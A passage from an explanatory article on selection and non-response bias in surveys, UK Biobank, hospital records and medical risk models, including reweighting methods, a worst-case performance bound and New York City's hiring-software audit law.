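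The US Current Population Survey recorded a fall in the foreign-born population in 2025, which raises the same question. Immigrants may have left the country, or those who stayed may have become less willing to answer a government survey. According to Economics Observatory, the survey's overall response rate has fallen from more than 90% in 2010 to below 70%, but this does not show whether the rate fell faster among immigrants than among other people.

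Immigrants' departures should also appear in records that don't depend on voluntary answers. If the number of foreign-born people on payrolls held steady while the survey count fell, refusals would be the more likely explanation. A fall in both would be harder to interpret, since immigrants can lose their jobs or their permission to work without leaving the country.

### Adding fairness to official quality standards

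Statistical offices increasingly use machine learning to produce statistics and process survey data. Their quality framework for these algorithms includes standards such as accuracy and reproducibility. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, propose adding fairness as a separate standard and examining how it interacts with the others. They argue that treating fairness only as a legal or ethical matter can limit which groups an office examines.

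Schenk and Kern propose checking a model's accuracy within many groups as well as overall. If a model that sorts job descriptions into occupations is right for 76% of people in a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and for 96% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 94%. They also suggest using algorithms to search for groups that a model treats unfairly and for biases in how the data were produced, so that an office is not limited to categories chosen in advance.

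They also want the framework to cover the data as well as the algorithm, and to address how changes in the data over time affect fairness. The LFS shows why both matter, because a model trained on its 2021 data, when employees were over-represented, would have been applied to a different mix of respondents in 2023.

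## UK Biobank: a very large sample of volunteers

UK Biobank is a research database of health records, questionnaires, physical measurements and blood samples from half a million people. It recruited only about one in 18 of the people it invited, whereas the Labour Force Survey now gets answers from about a quarter of the households it approaches. Scientists had used UK Biobank in more than 3,200 published papers by 2023, and developers train and test models of disease risk on it.

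Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank wrote to 9,238,453 National Health Service patients aged 40 to 69 who lived within about 25 miles of one of 22 assessment centres. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, report that 503,317 of them (5.45%) joined. The project kept basic details of most people who didn't join, so the researchers could calculate participation rates directly.

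| Characteristic | Higher participation | Lower participation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women, 6.4% | Men, 5.1% | 1.3 |
| Age | 60 and over, 9% | 40 to 44, 3% | 3 |
| Deprivation of area | Least deprived, 8.3% | Most deprived, 3.1% | 2.7 |
| Region | South West England, 9.6% | West Scotland, 4.3% | 2.2 |

These details did not include ethnicity or health. Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, obtained both from 2011 census records for people of the right age living near the centres. In this eligible population, 88.8% of people were White and 9.3% reported poor health, compared with 94.6% and 4.4% of participants. White people were therefore about 2.2 times as likely to join as everyone else, and people in poor health were less than half as likely to join as other people.

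Most of the assessment centres were in cities, and the people they invited were more ethnically diverse than the country as a whole. The ethnic gap between those invited and those who took part is therefore easy to miss in a national comparison. Fry and colleagues compared participants with everyone in the same age range in Great Britain, of whom 94.5% were White in the 2001 census and 91.3% in 2011, and the biobank looked close to representative.

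Participants were also less likely to smoke, and far fewer had heart disease. Among people aged 70 to 74, the death rate in the biobank was lower than in the general population by 46.2% for men and 55.5% for women.

### Why half a million people are not enough

With about 489,000 answers to the health question, the margin of error from chance alone is less than 0.1 percentage points, but the biobank's figure for poor health is 4.9 points too low. A random sample of 35 eligible people would typically be off by about as much if everyone in it responded. Recruiting another half a million volunteers in the same way would shrink the margin of error but would not correct the 4.9-point error.

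At a response rate of 5.45%, the covariance formula allows a bias of up to 4.2 standard deviations. The error for poor health is far smaller, at about 0.17 standard deviations, but it is enough to halve the apparent rate of poor health.

### Whether associations survive

Many researchers accept that the biobank gives the wrong rates of illness but defend its use for studying causes. Fry and colleagues argue that relationships between exposures and diseases can apply widely even if participants are unrepresentative. A study of whether smoking causes lung cancer, for example, needs plenty of smokers and non-smokers, but their proportions don't have to match the population's.

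Van Alten and colleagues tested this defence on 21 associations measurable in both the biobank and the census, and all 21 differed. In the census, people in poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely than other people to have paid work. In the biobank, the gap was 30 points. Some associations had opposite signs in the two datasets. People born before 1950 were about 5 points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but about half a point less likely in the biobank. Women were slightly more likely than men to have been born before 1950 in the census, but less likely in the biobank.

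An example with invented joining rates shows how a sign can change.

| | Older people | Younger people |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| In poor health | 1,000 (10%) | 600 (6%) |
| Join, if in poor health | 3%, or 30 people | 3%, or 18 people |
| Join, if not in poor health | 9%, or 810 people | 4%, or 376 people |
| Participants in poor health | 3.6% | 4.6% |

Healthy older people are the most likely to join here, perhaps because many are retired and have time. Poor health cuts the joining rate by two-thirds among older people but by only a quarter among younger people, so the older participants look healthier.

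If poor health had cut the joining rate by the same proportion at every age, the odds ratio between age and health would have been correct. The defence can therefore hold even when joining depends on both the exposure and the disease. It fails when the disease changes the joining rate by a different proportion in people with the exposure than in people without it. Differences in percentage points are less robust than odds ratios, since they can shrink just because the disease is rarer in the sample.

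The 21 associations were a hard test because they linked characteristics such as age, health and employment that strongly affect who volunteers. Volunteering seems to distort medical associations less. *Exploring health in the UK Biobank* cites a comparison with 18 cohorts that had conventional response rates, in which associations with risk factors had the same direction but differed in strength. When van Alten and colleagues corrected for volunteering, most links between lifestyle and death changed little, with the exception of exercise. Before the correction, people who did no physical activity died at 1.34 times the rate of those who did more than 7.5 hours a week. Afterwards, the ratio was 2.03.

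### Weighting volunteers to the census

The correction was the standard reweighting, which medical researchers call inverse probability weighting. It took four steps:

1. The researchers started with a 5% sample of the 2011 census, which had a response rate of 95%, and kept the 687,491 people who matched the biobank's age range and catchment areas.
2. They combined these records with those of 491,268 biobank participants. Both sources recorded year of birth, sex, ethnicity, education, employment status, region, housing tenure, number of cars, self-reported health and whether the person lived alone.
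3. They fitted a probit model, which converts a weighted sum of characteristics into a probability, to predict whether a record came from the biobank. Including every pair of characteristics gave 4,820 predictors, and a technique called LASSO removed those that added little.
4. They gave each participant a weight based on the model's prediction, with larger weights for the kinds of people who seldom joined.

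The probability in step 3 is not the chance that an invited person joined, because the combined file contains only a sample of the people who were eligible. Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023), in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, who built a separate set of weights, used this conversion:

w = (1 − P) / P

P is the predicted probability that a record came from the biobank, and each biobank record gets a weight of (1 − P)/P. Suppose the reference sample has 300 renters and 100 owners, and the biobank has 100 renters and 200 owners. In the combined file, P is 1/4 for renters and 2/3 for owners, so the weights are 3 and 0.5. The weighted biobank then has 300 renters and 100 owners, the same mix as the reference sample. Weights of 1/P would have given 400 renters and 300 owners, the mix in the combined file.

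The census weights brought the biobank much closer to the eligible population:

| | Eligible population | Biobank | Weighted biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age in 2011 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 56.2 |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| In poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Own their home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| University education | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |

On average, weighting removed 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no characteristics and 78% in associations between characteristics with more values, such as age and years of education. This test is partly circular, because the weights were built from the same characteristics. When van Alten and colleagues left both characteristics in an association out of the participation model, the weights still removed about 69% of the bias. The 69% figure is probably a better guide to how well the weights work for characteristics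 the census doesn't ask about, though it may be too high for traits less closely tied to social position.

In the federal employee survey, weighting may have moved the estimate further from the truth, and nobody had a complete count of satisfied employees to check it against. For UK Biobank, the census provides such a check, but only for the characteristics it records. Personality, which it does not record, may also affect who volunteers. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (Barry, Gholipourshahraki and colleagues, 2026) warns that if unmeasured factors drive participation, weighting changes the estimates and can give a false impression that the bias has gone.

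Barry and colleagues cite evidence that biobank participants with schizophrenia have milder symptoms and lower genetic risk than is typical. Schoeler and colleagues found that weighting increases the share of people with schizophrenia in the sample. But it does so by counting mild cases more heavily, so it can't add the severe cases that are missing.

An alternative, the Heckman correction, models participation and the outcome together and allows unmeasured factors to affect both. It needs at least one variable that affects participation but has no direct effect on the outcome, and it assumes the unmeasured factors follow a particular distribution. Barry and colleagues describe its use in a genetic study of reasoning scores from the biobank's follow-up, where only 3 of 11 associations remained significant after the correction.

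### The cost in precision

Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few people end up counting for many. If the weights average 1, the effective sample size is:

effective n = n / (1 + variance of the weights)

If half of 1,000 participants have a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the weights have a variance of 0.25 and the effective sample size is 800. The census weights vary much more. Van Alten and colleagues estimate that, for a typical association, the 491,268 weighted participants are as informative as a representative sample of about 157,000, or 32% as many people. The percentage ranges from 24% to 41%, depending on the association.

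A sample of 157,000 is still far larger than those of most health surveys, so the loss matters little for common conditions. It matters more for rare diseases and for genetic effects, which are usually tiny. Van Alten and colleagues advise new biobanks to ask some of the same questions as a census, so that researchers can calculate weights later. *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting* applies this kind of weighting to the American programme.

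### Which genetic results changed

A genome-wide association study tests many DNA variants, one at a time, for a link with a trait such as height. Schoeler and colleagues repeated such studies for 19 traits with weights based on 14 variables from the Health Survey for England. The variables included smoking, drinking, income and body mass index, which the census does not record. But the Health Survey sample they used as a reference had only 21,816 people, and the survey's own response rate was between 64% and 68%. The analysis covered only White participants in England. Weighting reduced the effective sample size from as many as 283,749 to about 102,000.

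Across all the traits, 1,690 associations were significant with or without weights. Weighting reduced the estimated effect by at least a fifth in 25% of them and increased it by at least a fifth in 17%. The researchers found no evidence that any effect changed direction. Heritability, the share of variation in a trait that the variants account for, changed by 1.5 percentage points on average and never by more than 5.

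Genetic correlations, which measure how much the same variants influence two traits, changed more. The correlation between body mass index and smoking fell from 0.27 to 0.13, and the one between insomnia and risk-taking rose from 0.02 to 0.31. But only 5 of the 153 changes were statistically significant, so some of the larger ones may be noise. Results for education, diet, smoking and body mass index changed most, while those for cholesterol and blood pressure changed less. This fits the fact that participation depends heavily on education and lifestyle.

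In *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2025) used their census weights and reached a different conclusion. For variants already linked to a trait, weighting increased the average effect by 11% for years of education, 18% for alcohol consumption and 2% for height, but reduced it by 16% for breast cancer.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each team chose its variants. Schoeler and colleagues looked at variants whose associations were significant in UK Biobank itself. Such associations tend to be overestimated, because chance error can push a variant over the significance threshold. A second estimate with different weights would therefore often be smaller even without volunteer bias. Van Alten and colleagues avoided this problem by taking variants from studies that did not include UK Biobank. Their weights also accounted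 for region, one of the strongest predictors of participation.

Precision fell sharply, and the number of significant variants for body mass index dropped from 1,205 to 127. Some of the lost associations may have appeared only because of who volunteered, but the larger standard errors would also have made many real ones non-significant.

Researchers can check for participation bias without outside data by testing whether genetic variants outside the sex chromosomes are associated with sex. No known biological mechanism allows these variants to determine a person's sex, so an association suggests that genes affect men's and women's participation differently. In the unweighted UK Biobank data, these variants appeared to explain 2.1% of the variation in sex. Schoeler and colleagues found that weighting lowered the figure to 1.2%, which was no longer statistically different from zero.

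### Risk models and calibration

A risk model is well calibrated if, among people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% develop the disease. Calibration depends on the actual rate of disease, so it is more vulnerable to volunteer bias than AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks people.

*Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population* followed 466,163 participants who were free of cancer when they joined. Over a median of 12 years, 47,535 developed cancer. Based on national rates for people of the same age, sex and year of birth, 52,840 cases were expected, so incidence in the biobank was 10% lower. A model that was perfectly calibrated for the population would appear to overestimate cancer risk by 11% when tested on the biobank. A model fitted to the biobank would predict 10% too few cases in the population.

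Incidence among UK Biobank participants was more than 30% below the national rate for lung, cervical, oesophageal, and head and neck cancers, but 20% above it for prostate cancer and melanoma. The researchers suggest that health-conscious men may have more prostate tests, which find cancers that would otherwise go unnoticed. They also think the higher incidence of prostate cancer may explain why the CanRisk-Prostate model appeared to underestimate risk in the biobank.

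Suppose a lung cancer model underestimates everyone's risk by 30%, and a clinic offers scans to people with a predicted risk of at least 1.5%. A patient would then need a true risk of about 2.1% to qualify, and the model's AUC would not reveal the error.

Overall cancer incidence in UK Biobank was 15% below the national rate for women and 5% below it for men. A model of total cancer risk fitted to the biobank would therefore underestimate national risk more for women than for men. A fairness audit on biobank data would not detect this, because the predictions would match the recorded outcomes for both sexes. The gap between the sexes seems to come mainly from cancers that affect one sex, such as prostate cancer, since none of the 20 cancers that occur in both showed a significant gap.

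Cancer incidence was furthest below the national rate among the least deprived participants and those with the highest incomes. For prostate cancer and melanoma, incidence was above the national rate, and the excess was largest among better-off participants. But the national rates were not broken down by deprivation, so affluent volunteers were compared with the average person of their age and sex. Some of the difference would have appeared even if every affluent person had joined, because affluent people have lower rates of some cancers.

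The researchers propose using their ratios to adjust predicted risks to match national rates. For a cancer with a ratio of 0.7, they would divide each predicted risk by 0.7. A single ratio works only if volunteers' risk is lower by the same proportion in every group, but for 13 of the 25 cancers studied, the ratio varied with deprivation or income.

Researchers who test existing models on the biobank face the same problem. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison* (Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues, 2026) tested QRISK3, SCORE2 and PREVENT, three models that doctors use to predict heart disease and strokes. The AUC was 0.71 to 0.75 for women and 0.68 to 0.69 for men, and the models mostly overestimated risk. The researchers give the volunteers' good health as one explanation. Another is that QRISK3 and PREVENT were developed with medical records, which over-represent people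 with health problems.

Kastrati and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models overestimate risk in the general population and that recalibrating them may be worthwhile. Biobank data alone can't support that conclusion. If participants have fewer heart attacks than other people with the same recorded risk factors, lowering the predictions to match the participants' rates would leave some patients in the general population without treatment they need.

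Delphi-2M was trained on the health histories of 402,799 biobank participants to predict more than 1,000 diseases. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* reports an average AUC of 0.69 on later biobank records and 0.67 on Danish population registers, without retraining. The model therefore ranked patients by risk almost as well among people who had not volunteered, but AUC does not measure whether its predicted rates were right for them.

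The developers also found that Delphi-2M had learned patterns from the way the biobank collected its data. Participants had to be alive to join, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment, which affected the model's estimates of mortality. The data also lacked hospital records for some participants. For diseases recorded only in hospitals, the model predicted rates about ten times higher for people who already had another hospital record. Some of that difference may reflect real illness, but the developers attribute part of it to the missing records. The model predicted lower disease rates for White participants and higher rates for more deprived ones. These gaps also appear in the biobank's own data, which cannot show whether they are the same size in the population.

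### Who was invited and who agreed

UK Biobank invited people from across its catchment areas, so most of the gaps in its sample within those areas arose from who chose to take part. The early participants in the Framingham Heart Study were almost all white, a problem that began with the choice of where to recruit. Weighting could not have fixed this because the study had almost no participants from the missing groups to weight more heavily.

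Enrolment in a biobank can be low even when most people who are invited agree to join. In *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication*, Pimplaskar, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.57 million patients of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) health system. Of these, 104,516 had joined its ATLAS biobank, which is less than 7% and close to UK Biobank's rate. But 64% of the patients who were invited accepted, which implies that only about one patient in ten was invited.

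White people made up 57.3% of participants and 43% of other patients. The researchers didn't know who was invited, so they couldn't tell how much of this gap came from the invitations and how much from refusals. The largest difference was in health care: 70.2% of participants had their regular doctor at UCLA, compared with 21.8% of other patients. In an earlier version of the study, Pimplaskar and colleagues report that participants had 12.8 days with medical visits a year, compared with 6.7 for the rest. They also had more diagnoses. Unlike UK Biobank, which attracted unusually healthy people, ATLAS recruited patients who were sicker than average.

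The team weighted participants using five characteristics: age, having a regular doctor at UCLA, frequency of visits, and two measures of neighbourhood disadvantage. They checked 1,879 known links between genetic variants and diseases. According to the published summary, weighting replicated 54% more of them, but that figure compares the 335 links found only with weights to the 217 found only without them. Including the 389 links found both ways, the team replicated 724 links with weights and 606 without, an increase of 19.5%.

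That increase is surprising, because weighting sharply reduced the number of significant results in UK Biobank. Enrolment bias may have hidden real associations in ATLAS, as the researchers believe. The comparison also depends on how they calculated the standard errors, since Barry and colleagues note that weighted genetic studies need a method that accounts for the weights. These weights make ATLAS resemble UCLA's patients, not the population of Los Angeles, which includes people who rarely or never see a doctor.

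## Hospital records used to predict illness in the wider population

Many prediction models have the same gap as UCLA's weighted biobank, because developers train them on hospital records and then use them on a wider population. People appear in these records when they receive care, without having to volunteer or fill in a questionnaire. Whether they receive care depends on whether they are ill, can pay, can get to a clinic and trust the staff.

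### How people get into health records

*Bayesian Superpopulation Models for Population-Based Diabetes Surveillance* (Anthopolos, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses records from three US networks of health systems to estimate how many children have type 1 diabetes. The researchers counted a child as covered if the child had used the network that year or in the previous two. In 2018 the records covered 3.7 million children, or 25% of those living in the 135 counties studied. Coverage was 61% in a network of children's medical centres and 15% in a Florida network.

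The ethnic skew also varied between networks. White children made up 33% of the Florida records but 45% of the local child population. In a network led from Chicago, they made up 42% of the records but 37% of the population. A correction that suits one network could therefore make another's data worse.

Weighting by age, sex and race assumes that a child with diabetes is no more likely to appear in the records than another child of the same age, sex and race. This is doubtful, because type 1 diabetes requires regular care. Anthopolos and colleagues instead used three statistical models that also adjust for geography, and these gave higher diabetes rates than the raw records. But if children with diabetes are more likely to be in the records, the raw rates may already have been too high. The researchers had no complete count to check the rates against.

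Cost and other barriers keep some people away from care. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) studied 134,513 participants in *All of Us* who had answered questions about access to care and shared their health records. In the previous year, 43% had trouble affording care and 35% had delayed it, for reasons including out-of-pocket costs, nervousness and being unable to take time off work. *Sociodemographic Drivers of Delays in Seeking Medical Care* also analysed delays caused by travel and caregiving duties.

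Participants who had trouble getting care had less complete records. For 29 of 37 conditions, people who reported the condition were more likely to have no record of it if they had trouble getting care. Among people who reported high blood pressure, 47% of those with access problems had no record of it, compared with 41% of those without. Records are often missing even for people without access problems, partly because people receive care from several providers, which *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* describes as a source of missing data. Participants may also misreport their conditions.

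Zink and colleagues then trained a model on the records to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within two years. It identified 66% of new cases among people without access problems, 58% among those who had trouble affording care and 57% among those who had delayed it. Adding participants' self-reported conditions raised the figure for those who had trouble affording care to 69%. These differences are less certain than the paper's narrow margins of error suggest, because the sample contained only about 310 new cases. The diagnoses the model was trained to predict also came from the records, so someone with undiagnosed diabetes counted as healthy.

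Illness has the opposite effect, because sick people generate more data. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients in the study's severe-illness category had laboratory results on 5 times as many days as the healthiest patients, and medication orders on nearly 7 times as many. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore select sicker ones. Hospital data can over-represent illness among people who get care easily and still miss illness among people who have trouble getting it.

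### A limit on how badly a model can perform

A developer would like to know how a model trained on hospital records will perform in the wider population before anyone uses it there. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, give the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which its developers trained on data from three health systems. After hospitals across the US adopted it, critics found that it performed poorly outside those three systems.

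If the developer knew everything that affected who entered the records, and had population data on all of it, they could estimate the model's performance by reweighting. In practice, a census might show how income and education combine across the population, while another source gives only the overall rate of disability. Liu and colleagues use this partial information to calculate a worst case for the model's performance.

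They measure errors by log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gives someone a 12% risk and the person falls ill, the loss is −ln(0.12), or 2.12. If the person stays well, it is −ln(0.88), or 0.13. The bound is:

population loss ≤ mean over the records of (w × φ × loss)

The factor w corrects for the known causes of selection, such as income. It is the share of the population with a given set of known characteristics, divided by the share of the records with the same set. Researchers applied the same method, inverse probability weighting, to UK Biobank.

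The factor φ allows for causes that the hospital recorded but that lack detailed population data. Among recorded patients with the same known characteristics, the probability of a given combination of predictors and outcome can vary with the value of such a cause. For each record, φ is the largest of these probabilities for its combination, divided by their average.

Suppose the hidden cause is disability, and a combination occurs in 30% of disabled patients and 10% of other patients. If one patient in ten is disabled, the combination occurs in 12% of all patients, so φ is 0.30 / 0.12, or 2.5. That would be the right correction if everyone in the population were disabled. If half the population were disabled, the combination would occur in 20% of people, and the right correction would be 0.20 / 0.12, or 1.67.

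The proof works as follows:

1. The population loss equals a weighted mean over the records, where each record's weight is how common its characteristics and outcome are in the population divided by how common they are in the records.
2. This weight is the product of w and a second ratio, which compares people who have the same known characteristics.
3. The top of the second ratio is an average over the values of the hidden cause. The hospital's data supply the probability at each value, but not how common each value is in the population.
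4. An average cannot exceed its largest term. Replacing the average with that term gives φ, and because losses are never negative, the result cannot be lower than the true loss.

The calculated worst case can be worse than any result that could actually occur. In the same example, suppose the combination is just having the illness, w equals 1, and the model predicts a 12% risk for everyone.

| | Share who are ill | Mean log loss |
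|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, 10% disabled | 12% | 0.37 |
| Population, if half are disabled | 20% | 0.53 |
| Population, if all are disabled | 30% | 0.73 |
| Bound | | 0.75 |

The bound exceeds 0.73 because the formula takes the maximum separately for each kind of record. For ill patients, it uses the value of φ that would be correct if everyone were disabled, and for healthy patients, the value that would be correct if nobody were.

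The developer also has to work out which recorded variables affect whether a person enters the records. Liu and colleagues do this with an algorithm that needs only the population mean and variance of each candidate variable. It models the probability of entering the records so that the reweighted records match the population figures, then repeats the fit on 1,000 resampled datasets. It treats variables whose estimated effect is reliably different from zero as causes. It can't identify a cause that the hospital never recorded, such as distrust of doctors, although a recorded variable might partly stand in for it.

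### Testing the bound

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 255,612 *All of Us* participants, whom they treated as the whole population. They simulated selection by making each person's chance of entering the records depend on characteristics such as age, income, insurance and housing. They then trained models on the selected people to predict diseases from factors such as blood pressure and smoking. Because they had everyone's data, they could calculate the true population loss and compare it with the bound.

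The tests covered 30 prediction tasks, each repeated 20 times, with every possible split of the causes of selection into known and hidden. When the causes affected selection in combination, the bound was valid, meaning not appreciably below the true loss, in 97% of tests. The next best method, ordinary inverse probability weighting on the known causes, met this standard in 82%. When each cause had a separate, additive effect, the figures were 91% for the bound and 80% for the best alternative.

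This comparison favours the bound because the other methods try to estimate the loss itself, and an unbiased estimate would fall below the true value about half the time. In the test with combined effects, their average error was about −0.01, while the bound was too high by an average of 0.06. For a developer deciding whether a model is safe to use, an overestimate may be better than an underestimate, but it could also lead the developer to reject a model that works well.

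The researchers kept only tasks in which selection raised the log loss by at least 0.03, so the results don't show how often selection does serious harm. They do show that an average overestimate of 0.06 can be twice the increase in log loss that the method is meant to detect.

To test the bound with real selection, Liu and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-IV, a public database of more than 200,000 emergency patients at one US hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They used *All of Us* as the population. They could calculate the true loss in *All of Us* for high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, and the bound came much closer to it than the other methods did.

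Two tasks provide little evidence, and the researchers again chose tasks with a sizeable gap. Besides covering different people, the two databases use different diagnostic codes. The researchers also divided measurements such as blood pressure into three categories separately in each database, so the same category could cover different values. For a third model, which predicted death within eight hours, the method suggested that loss would be higher in the population, but *All of Us* had no matching outcome to check this against.

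### When the bound can fail

The guarantee holds only if, among people with the same causes of selection, those in the records have the same mix of predictors and outcomes as those outside them. This rules out selection driven by the outcome, because the algorithm can't treat the outcome itself as a hidden cause. Hospital data are especially likely to have this problem. If chest pain from heart disease brings people to hospital, a model of heart disease violates the condition unless other recorded causes, such as general health, account for the difference between people in the records and everyone else.

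Like any reweighting, the bound also requires every kind of person in the population to have some chance of appearing in the records. Even a hospital with some uninsured patients may have too few to estimate the probabilities in φ. In simulations, the bound fell below the true loss more often when samples were small, selection was strong or the model used many predictors. It also did no better than the other methods when the causes of selection were continuous and followed a bell curve. Liu and colleagues therefore focus on data with few categories.

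They offer three checks for developers who can't calculate the true loss:

- The first compares the estimated probability of entering the records among recorded patients and in the population. Very different distributions suggest that some kinds of people are nearly absent from the records.
- The second measures how uneven the weights are, using the design effect, which is the actual sample size divided by the effective one. A cautious developer might worry about values well above 10. With mild selection, the average was 50 in simulated populations of 1,000 people and 1.4 in much larger ones.
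- The third divides the patients by their estimated probability of entering the records, trains a model on one part and tests it on the others. If the identified causes explain selection fully, the model should work about equally well in each part.

The third check uses only patients in the records, so it can't show how they differ from people who never came. It also depends on the algorithm having found the right hidden causes. The other two checks don't depend on this, but comparing the probabilities of entering the records is informative only if the main causes of selection are among the known ones. Passing all three checks makes the bound more credible but doesn't prove it.

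The bound also covers only the average loss across the population, and Liu and colleagues recommend developing separate bounds for subgroups.

### How well *All of Us* represents the population

Participants in *All of Us* are volunteers, although Liu and colleagues describe the programme as nationally representative. They join through the programme's website, at outreach events or through health-care providers, and *Access to oral health care and its social determinants across the lifespan* notes that the programme does not use a statistical sampling frame. About two-thirds enrolled through partner institutions, according to *Characterizing Social Determinants of Health in GI Cancer Surgery*. The rest volunteered directly, and the programme may be unable to link their health records automatically.

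*Prevalence of Risk Factors and Established Cardiovascular Disease* (Yang, Admassu and colleagues, 2025) compared participants with a weighted national health survey. The last two columns of the table overlap because some participants both shared their records and completed the medical history survey.

| | US adults | *All of Us*, linked health records | *All of Us*, completed medical history survey |
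|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 52% | 70% |
| Black | 11% | 20% | 9% |
| Asian | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| More than 12 years of education | 60% | 67% | 83% |
| No health insurance | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| Fair or poor health | 18% | 26% | 21% |

The programme deliberately recruits groups that have been under-represented in medical research. Compared with their share of US adults, Black people are over-represented among participants with linked records but under-represented among those who completed the survey. Researchers who limit their sample to people with survey answers can therefore reintroduce the under-representation that recruitment had corrected.

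Wang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Weighting the United States All of Us Research Program data*, studied 100,391 participants with complete answers. Of these, 67% were college graduates, compared with 30% of US adults, and 95% had seen a doctor within a year, compared with 83%. Weighting by age, sex, race, region, income and home ownership lowered the share of graduates only to 66%. It reduced the average gap from the national figures by only 19% across six measures of health, behaviour and insurance.

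Even that improvement may be overstated, because most of it came from smoking. Wang and colleagues give the national share of people who have ever smoked as 16%, but it is 41% in the survey used by Yang and colleagues, so the questions probably differed. Without smoking, the average gap fell by only 11%. For high blood pressure, weighting moved the figure further from the national one.

This limits the MIMIC-IV comparison because both databases contain few people who avoid doctors, and *All of Us* participants with linked records are more often in poor health than US adults in general. A model trained on hospital patients could therefore perform worse in the real population than it did in *All of Us*. The simulated tests are not affected, since Liu and colleagues defined the *All of Us* participants as the population.

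### Tests that doctors order only for some patients

Selection continues after a person becomes a patient, because doctors order tests when they suspect a problem. A model that needs a test result can be trained only on patients who had the test. *Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models* (Delord, 2026) illustrates this with the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which predicts whether patients with chronic kidney disease will progress to kidney failure.

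The commonly used version has four predictors: age, sex, a blood-based estimate of how well the kidneys filter, and the amount of the protein albumin in the urine. A review of 59 studies found that 81% of patients with chronic kidney disease had their filtration monitored, but only 47% had the urine test. In UK primary care, fewer than 25% of patients with moderate or severe disease had a urine test within a year, compared with about 37% of those whose doctors had formally registered them as having the disease.

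Poor kidney filtration, symptoms or diabetes can each prompt a urine test. Restricting the data to tested patients can therefore distort the link between each predictor and kidney failure. Delord calls this collider restriction bias, because having a test result is a common effect of a patient's filtration and other signs of risk.

In a follow-up, *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026), Delord distinguishes reasons for testing that cause bias from those that don't. If doctors decide whom to test using only predictors already in the model, such as age and filtration, the tested patients don't represent all patients, but their average risk matches that of others with the same age and filtration. Bias arises when doctors also respond to signs of disease that the model leaves out.

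In an invented example, a group of patients have the same age, sex and kidney filtration rate. Half have diabetes and a 10% risk of kidney failure, and the other half have a 2% risk, so the average is 6%. Doctors test 60% of those with diabetes and 20% of the rest. People with diabetes then make up three-quarters of the tested patients, whose average risk is 8%, and one-third of the untested patients, whose average risk is 4.7%. A model trained on the tested patients using only age, sex and filtration rate would give the untested patients a risk of 8%.

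Developers often fill in missing results with values predicted from other patients, which is called imputation. Delord proves that this doesn't remove the error if the values come from tested patients with the same age, sex and filtration. On average, those values match the results of people whom doctors had reason to test, so the four-predictor model would also give untested patients a risk of about 8%.

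Delord analyzed 11,362 intensive care stays from an earlier version of MIMIC. Doctors had measured lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, within the first day in 50.6% of them. Of the patients with a lactate result, 18.4% died in hospital, compared with 10.3% of those without one. A model that used routine predictors but not lactate, trained on the measured patients, predicted that 12.3% of the unmeasured patients would die. Those predictors therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the difference in death rates, but the model still overestimated the unmeasured patients' risk by 2 percentage points. Adding lactate and imputing the missing values barely changed the error.

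The hospital had recorded whether patients without a lactate result died, so Delord could measure the error directly. A developer can do the same wherever untested patients' outcomes are recorded, and then recalibrate the predictions separately for tested and untested patients, because the two groups have different errors. For people who never entered the records, the developer has no outcomes to check and must use outside data or a worst-case bound.

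## New York City's hiring audits: applicants who do not state race or sex

Like the hospital in Delord's study, an employer that screens job applicants with software knows every applicant's outcome, in this case whether the software selected them. But it often doesn't know their race or sex, which is a case of item non-response. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to audit hiring software for differences by race and sex, and the calculations leave out applicants whose race or sex is unknown.

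### What the law requires

The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). It covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to assess applicants and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice.

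*The Rules of the City of New York* require the auditor of a tool that selects applicants to calculate the selection rate for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers set their own cut-offs, and two groups with equal shares above the median can differ greatly in the share that meets an employer's cut-off.

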